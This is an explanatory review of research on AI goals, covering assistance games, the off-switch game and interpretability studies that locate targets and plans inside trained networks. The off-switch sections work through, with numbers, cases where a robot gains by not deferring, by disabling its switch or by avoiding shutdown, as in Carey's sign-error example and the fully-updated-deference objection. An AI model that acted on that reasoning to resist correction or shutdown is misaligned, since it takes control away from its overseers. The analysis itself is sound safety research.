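*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to bodies and physical objects. Its model simulates hands, blocks and gravity, and treats plans that take more energy as less probable. Sixty people watched someone make a first move with some blocks and judged which of two structures the person was building, or saw the finished structure and judged which of two first moves had led to it. The model's estimates correlated with their judgments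 at 0.88, higher than those of simpler models and of ChatGPT 5.0, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced.

A high correlation shows that a model's guesses are similar to people's, which is useful for an assistant, but the guesses may still be wrong. The lists of goals were also short, with two in the block task and three to 20 in the earlier tests.

### Assistance games

A robot that watches its owner every morning can learn that the owner wants coffee, but it should not try to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot a fixed aim, to maximize the person's reward, and the robot has to find out what that reward is. Researchers now usually call this setup an assistance game.

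Formally, the game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. It resembles a Markov decision process with two players, a person with actions Aᴴ and a robot with actions Aᴿ. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on a parameter θ from the set Θ. Both players receive this reward, but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with the prior P₀ and updates it as it watches the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two can play optimally even if the robot chooses its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ, which takes the place of a stored goal.

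Because both players gain when the robot understands θ, the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, the person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, but the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From this, the robot would infer only that paperclips are worth more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

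### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that could disable its own off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it is bad. The robot therefore doesn't disable the off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

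If the person misjudges actions at a rate e, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this falls to 2, the value of acting at once. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting without deferring.

Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and not acting 0. If the action is good with probability p and the person misjudges it with probability e, the expected value of acting is 20p − 10 and that of deferring to the person is 10p − 10e. Deferring is better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be if it acts without asking.

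| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what a person wants gains nothing from deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove both results in general. With a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They give a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone a robot should not defer to. They also model people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and these mistakes do less harm than mistakes made at the constant rate used here.

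Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underestimates how much it knows keeps stopping to ask and makes poor choices about what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

A robot that is very confident about what a person wants gains so little from deferring that even a small chance of misunderstanding them can make deferring the worse choice. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear the answer. With these numbers, mistaking yes for no, or no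 for yes, in just over 1.2% of cases makes asking the worse choice.

Neth also questions whether such a robot would choose to get the information. The proof assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can prefer not to learn, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation in large problems, so a realistic robot would have to allow for errors in its updating.

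A robot is sometimes right not to defer to people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether not deferring is desirable or a flaw, and cites Ryan Carey for the view that it is a flaw.

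### When the prior leaves out the true goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the programmers may have made a mistake. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and advises the robot. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the robot's program contains a sign error and calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

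The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and learns from the person, but it rates the risky option higher whatever θ is, so no advice can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The person then loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person would do better not to use the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects a value of 54 from carrying on.

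Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code obedience to the switch. The person advises the safe option and orders a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. The outcome is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it does not, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can, and then the loss occurs again.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down also causes problems. If the reward is large, even a robot that is working properly will switch itself off. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have received by staying on, the smallest benefit from avoiding the off switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

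These games show that uncertainty about what a person wants cannot replace a switch that works whatever the robot believes. They don't show that uncertainty makes things worse, because a sign error would also make a robot with a fixed reward function fail. One could try to include every possible goal in the prior, but Carey replies that nobody can compute with such a prior and that approximations of it could contain errors of their own.

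### A robot that has learned enough

Even a robot with a sound program becomes more certain as it learns, so it gains less from deferring. In the table above, the advantage of deferring to a perfect judge falls from 4 to 0.1 as the robot's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.99. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute about this problem between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised it as an objection, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games.

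The objection applies even before the robot has finished learning. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the person's past choices and then decide for itself. If it expected to judge wrongly 5% of the time, this plan would be worth 5.5, compared with 5 for deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time. A robot that expects to learn more later therefore has a reason to prevent a shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could have this effect.

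Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot that has correctly learned what someone wants does no harm by ignoring a mistaken order to stop. They attribute the harm to a prior that leaves out the true goal, as in Carey's games. The 2022 essay describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It could defer to people about the colour, but nothing they did would make it doubt that they want paperclips.

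I think the reply is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for robots whose designers got something wrong. Learning also makes a bad prior harder to detect. The paperclip AI might defer in early tests, while it was still uncertain about colour, and stop deferring once it was certain.

An agent that is certain what a person wants may still obey a request to stop. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent in an assistance game never keeps running when an attentive person would have asked it to stop. The agent must know the hidden variable behind the person's request, its decision to shut down must take effect, the person must not ask for a shutdown unnecessarily, and the agent must know what the person has observed. The last condition fails, for example, if the person smells smoke and the agent has no sense of smell.

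### Several goals that fit the same behaviour

Even with a wide prior, an observer may not be able to identify the true goal from the evidence. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Watching for longer settles some of these cases, but a perfect planner who wants the key in the corridor makes the same moves as someone who wants to avoid it and always chooses the worst possible step. The observer can't distinguish these two people by watching, however long it watches, so it has to assume something about how well people plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume a limited search. This assumption is plausible and fits human judgments, but the designers still had to supply it.

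Ambiguity can also prevent a person from correcting a robot in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who each have one more block to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so someone who wants A will certainly start at the side, and someone who wants B will do so half the time. If the robot's prior for A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

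b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, A is already impossible. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants A cannot get it, even though the robot considered A from the start and updated its beliefs correctly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to choose informative actions. Someone who wants B can make that unmistakable by putting the first block on top, and loses nothing by doing so. The robot can therefore take a block at the side to mean A, whatever its prior. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where every goal has its own signal and giving any signal leaves the person no worse off. When goals have to share signals, some ambiguity remains. The robot can also read too much into an action, since a person who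 wants B but puts the first block at the side without thinking will get A.

### Help with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

For years, researchers solved only assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house but can't see the plan. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (including air). There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

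A standard model-free method, PPO, barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Its neural network predicts which block the person wants in each cell and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates their value. A tree search like AlphaZero's then uses these predictions to plan.

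Training the assistant requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with search because the network alone built too slowly. The next table shows how this simulated person did on new houses with different assistants. The training of the two comparison assistants follows the stages used for language models, first predicting what builders do and then copying an expert helper.

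| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Trained to predict builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero's help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it had built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, the method that assistance games would replace, because single moves in this game are hard to rate.

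AssistanceZero's guess about the goal is unusually easy to read because it gives a probability for every block type in every cell. But with a slightly different simulated person, AssistanceZero did just as well without searching. In that faster mode, the network chooses an action directly from the history, and no planner uses the predicted house. Editing the prediction would therefore change the agent's actions only when it searches.

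Such methods also have theoretical limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who both learn over many rounds of play. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over time, approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share in every such game is computationally intractable. Particular games, such as building houses, may be easier than the worst case.

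Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models. Each message in a conversation would be an action, and θ would be a written description of a task that the assistant can't see. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and little to gain from persuading the user that faulty code worked. But it would learn what people mean from a simulated user, so it could misread real users wherever the simulation was wrong.

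## Looking for goals inside trained neural networks

AssistanceZero's prediction of the house is easy to read because its designers trained the network to output it. Most trained networks have no such output. If they contain anything like a goal, it is in their activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers look for it by trying to predict something from the activations or by changing them and watching what the agent does.

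### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe calculates a score for each possible answer k,

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe learns for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose someone trains a network to fetch the key in the corridor and stop. The network has to represent which cell it is in, but it doesn't need the distance to the door. A probe can still predict that distance perfectly, because for an agent without the key it is always the cell number plus four.

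In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of robot policies to predict a score that rose towards the end of a successful attempt and stayed at 0 throughout a failed one. On new attempts at familiar tasks, the best probes explained 74% of the variation in this score for the policy π₀.₅ and 76% for OpenVLA. But they also explained 69% for DINOv2 and 67% for CLIP, two general-purpose image encoders that do not control robots. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from what the scene looks like.

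A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. For example, a probe given a map of a maze might learn to solve the maze. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and comparing them with probes that see only the network's raw input.

An intervention changes the activations while the network is running. Researchers can set some of them to zero, replace them with activations from another run (patching) or add a fixed vector to them (steering). If behaviour changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size doesn't have this effect, the activations influence the behaviour. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may also store the same information elsewhere.

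### Targets, plans and standards of success

Someone searching a network for its goal might find a target, a plan or a standard of success. A target is the place or thing the agent is heading for, such as cell 4 in the corridor. A plan is the steps that lead there, such as two left and four right. A standard of success is the condition that makes cell 4 the right place to go, namely that the door is there.

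If the door moves, an agent that has only the target "cell 4" will keep going to cell 4, while an agent with the standard "be at the door" can work out a new target. Editing a target should therefore redirect the agent in the current level, and editing a standard should change what it heads for in every level.

### The maze network and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes towards the top right corner.

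In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances correctly predicted its choice of route in 82.4% of new cases. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence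 behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

Next, Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value by hand. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step of taking the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. These probabilities are per step, so at 0.647 the agent has only a 1.3% chance of walking directly to a square ten steps away, although it may also arrive after a detour.

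Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't capture. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues call this retargeting, but I think the edit is closer to giving the network false information about where the cheese is. In STRIPS, the equivalent edit would change a fact in the description of the current state, not the goal formula. Another of their experiments fits this reading. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it often made the network act as if there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more.

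The study therefore found a representation of the agent's target, but not a separate standard such as "cheese is what counts". That standard is probably spread across the weights that turn the cheese's position into moves. The same is true of the pull towards the corner. Adding a vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

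### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) plays the game well after model-free training. It has no built-in transition model or search procedure, but its three layers each run three times before every move.

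Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe used the 32 activations for that square and had only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board.

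The predictions across the whole board formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate.

They then edited the plans by adding the probes' weights wₖ to the activations g for a square. Each test level had a short route and a long one. The edit marked squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and marked the start of the long route with the direction to take. The next table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

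| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network contains plans and acts on them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, were able to read a similar network's plans without probes. Of that network's 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", where activity at a square shows which way a box or the agent will move from there.

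Editing the path channels for the agent's movements changed its next move as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

They also found part of a transition model in the network's weights. For example, activity in a channel for moving right spreads to the next square on the right. A wall produces negative activity that travels back along the route and erases it. Strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

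#### Is there a goal apart from the paths?

Eight of the other channels mostly mark the positions of targets, with some marking boxes or the agent. So the network represents targets separately from the paths. Signals from the target channels help stop a route from running past its target.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels carry plans from one step to the next by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Target positions could still be important despite the smaller drop, because the network receives the board as input at every step and can mark the targets again. A direct test would be to move the activity in the target channels to an ordinary square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

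The standard of success is harder to locate. In training, the network received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, and it lost 0.1 on every step. Activity in the path channels is a little like a value function, since targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it and the strongest route suppresses the others. But this activity doesn't fall as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because it connects a box to its target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer route. The preference for short routes is therefore an implicit goal that comes from the timing of the search, and no separate activation represents it.

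Researchers have called the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that uses its own internal search to pursue a goal it has learned. The evidence for search is strong, but there is less evidence for a separate goal, because the same activations represent both the plan and its value. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be encoded in the weights that start routes at target squares.

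### A language model's map of a grid

Unlike the maze and Sokoban networks, a language model can receive its goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text drawing of a whole grid, between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 in size, and an instruction to reach the goal square. It reasoned in writing and chose one step at a time.

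A probe with one hidden layer correctly identified the contents of about 70% of cells from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry, usually labelling the goal square correctly but labelling its neighbours as the goal too. Even on the largest grids, the best guess was on average less than two steps from the real goal. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

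Arghal and colleagues then evaluated the agent's steps against its own decoded map, since a wrong step may be a sensible attempt to reach the goal if the agent is mistaken about where the goal is. On average, 82.5% of its steps were optimal on the decoded map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

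That is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. About 87% of steps were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid explained the agent's steps slightly better than its supposed beliefs did. In open areas, two of the four possible steps often lie on a shortest route, so some wrong steps would fit an imprecise map by chance. The match improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a step to count as correct.

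They also tried to decode the next ten steps all at once. Their best decoder predicted the first step correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. It got the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases before the model reasoned. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction. The activations therefore contain the next step and a little information about a longer plan.

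Interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent had moved. This changed the agent's choices only when they patched all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer where the probes had worked did not change the agent's choices.

The agent also had a tendency its instructions did not mention. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

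In a follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They could predict from activations how settled the model's choice of next step was. But steering those activations towards a chosen step worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 words or word fragments of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases.

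Editing this agent's written reasoning had a much larger effect than intervening on the activations Okcu and colleagues tested. They added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding an unrelated sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

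### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a clearer example of a target in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked the model to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A language model produces one word or word fragment at a time, so it could have started the line without planning the ending. To find out whether it had, Lindsey and colleagues built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model from 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They traced which features had led to the word "rabbit", then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

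Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed too. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. When they activated a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", but only if they activated it at the line break. In 25 other poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" produced the chosen ending in 70% of cases.

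The model represents the end word as a target, and this target shapes the words that lead up to it. The rhyming sound is the closest thing to a standard of success in these studies, since it determines which words are candidates. But it seems to matter only in generating candidates, and there is no sign that the model later checks whether the chosen word rhymes. After a first line about a bot named Claude, the model originally wrote a second line that ended in "flawed". With "green" activated, it instead wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "Claude".

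Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their features may have missed the planned word. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering at the end of a line can change the next rhyme in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open-weight models at more than ten sizes. They could decode the future rhyme at the line break in all three families, but patching in activity from another poem showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Steering shows that activity at a certain point can influence the rhyme, while patching is a better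 test of whether it normally does.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examined Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In simple tasks, a feature for a planned word such as "accountant" made the models write "an" instead of "a". When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

### A robot that ignores "not"

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) looked for a representation of the goal inside OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They used ten simulated tasks in the same scene, so the model could identify the task only from the instruction.

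When a robot controlled by OpenVLA was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 95 of 120 attempts (79%) and completed no task in the other 25. With ordinary instructions, it succeeded 78% of the time. A probe for the robot's goal gave similar readings for an instruction and its negation, although another probe could detect the word "not" perfectly in layer 4 and with 76% accuracy in layer 28. The information about negation was present but made no detectable difference to what the robot did. OpenVLA had trained on only ten instructions for this scene, none with a negation, so other robots may do better.

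Srivastava and Aqlan also found that the right place to edit the goal depends on the layer. In layer 8, the goal is still in the activations for the words of the instruction, and adding a fixed vector to them made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 attempts. By layer 16, most of the information that determines the first part of the movement has moved to the end of the prompt. But OpenVLA produces each movement as a series of numbers, and it can still use the unedited instruction to calculate the later ones.

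Fixed vectors and edits made only before the movement began failed in all 158 attempts in layers 12 to 20. Patching the activations for every number in the movement worked in 15 of 18 attempts in layer 24. Most of these tests were small, and 0 successes out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

### Signals of success

The robot policies Zhang and colleagues studied contained information about how likely an attempt was to succeed. This information didn't only reflect elapsed time, because the π₀.₅ probe correctly ranked moments from the same task and time step about 92% of the time.

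They then used this probe to help choose actions. At each decision, a program sampled 16 possible movements from π₀.₅, tried the start of each in a simulator and picked one. On a plate-pushing task, success rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. But the program also used the simulator's reports of reward and success, so the probe may account for only part of the improvement. The experiment also doesn't show that π₀.₅ uses the signal when it acts alone.

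*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar signal in language models, a small set of "value neurons" whose activity reflects expected reward. Such a signal predicts success but doesn't specify what counts as success. The start of the corridor has a value of 0.59 if the goal is the door, but nobody could identify the goal from that number.

### The four tests applied

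The next table applies the four tests of explicitness to these networks. "Unknown" means that the experiments described here do not settle the question.

| Network | Can someone read the goal? | Can the agent or an observer check it? | Can someone replace it? | Can the agent store it without acting on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | the cheese's position, but not the rule for seeking it | an observer can check the position | partly, by editing the position | unknown |
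| Sokoban | target positions and paths | partly, because routes stop at targets | paths yes, targets unknown | later moves yes, goals unknown |
| Grid world | yes in the prompt, roughly in the activations | an observer can check the square | yes in the prompt, not by patching one layer | unknown |
| Rhyming | the end word, in about half of the poems | an observer can check the last word | the end word, in 70% of cases | partly, since "habit" was active but unused |
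| Robot arm | the named task, but not whether it is forbidden | an observer can check the task | yes, with edits in the right places | not when the instruction forbids the task |

The second test is easy for an observer who already knows what the activity means, but it is much harder to find a check that the network itself runs. The Sokoban network comes closest to running one, because it stops extending a route when the route reaches a target. This works like a goal test on the predicted position of one box, but winning the level requires all four boxes to be on targets.

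The Sokoban network can also postpone part of a plan. When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a separate "long-term" channel while a short-term channel guides the earlier one. After the agent makes the first push, the activity for the second moves into a short-term channel and begins to guide the agent's moves. This resembles a suspended goal in a BDI agent, except that the network stores a step towards the goal, not the goal itself.

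## What explicit goals change for behaviour and correction

The Sokoban network solves levels even though nobody has found a separate goal inside it. This suggests that goal-directed behaviour does not require an explicit goal, but this conclusion depends on what "goal-directed" means. Some researchers define the term by how a system behaves and others by how it works inside.

### Judging by behaviour

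The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming the system is optimizing that function predicts its decisions well.

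Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG(π) = max_π′ E_π[Σ_D (log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D))].

π is the system's actual policy, D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is the information it has when making that decision, and n_D is the number of options. π′ is a prediction of the system's behaviour. As candidates for π′, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves each possible average utility, and the score uses the candidate that predicts the system best. These candidates cover both skilled and clumsy agents without assuming anything else about them. The last term compares the prediction with a random guess, so a system that acts at random scores 0.

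In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always went away from it, because the measure also counts reliable avoidance as evidence of a goal.

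The door explains the six-step plan in the corridor far better than the key does. Only one of the 64 possible sequences reaches the door, so the hypothesis that the agent wants to be there predicts every step and scores ln 64, or 4.16. Thirty-one sequences end with the agent holding the key. The best prediction for that goal treats them as equally likely and scores ln(64/31), or 0.72. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a simulated grid from one square to four, the score also fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

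The two-rule controller gets the same scores as the planner, because it makes the same six moves.

### Judging by structure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, instead define an optimizer by its internal workings. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

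Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer. They distinguish its mesa-objective, which the search uses, from its behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its actions. A system that isn't an optimizer has only a behavioural objective, which may be as uninformative as "behave like a bottle cap".

### A thermostat, a table and a mistaken agent

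The two definitions disagree about some simple systems.

| System | Does a goal predict its behaviour? | Does it search using an internal objective? | Can someone replace its goal directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor planner | yes | yes | yes |
| Thermostat | yes, if the heating works | no | yes, with the dial |
| Lookup table copied from the planner | yes, as well as for the planner | no | no |
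| Network that seeks red things instead of doors | yes, but only new mazes reveal which goal | depends on the network | only if someone can find the goal |

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. We can predict every switch by assuming that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. If someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure falls to 0, because the measure never attributes a goal that the system cannot affect. Hubinger and colleagues would not call the thermostat an optimizer, because it does not search. But anyone can read the set temperature, compare it with the room's and change it, so the thermostat has an explicit goal even though it does not plan.

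The lookup table lists the planner's choice for each of the corridor's eight states and behaves exactly like the planner until someone moves the door. A planner with an updated transition model then finds a new route, while the table repeats the old one. A table covering every possible screen in the ARC-AGI-3 games would also be impossible to store, because the number of screens has more than 4,900 digits. A system that plays many such games well has to compute its moves, though not necessarily from an explicit goal.

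A capable agent can also pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might head for either.

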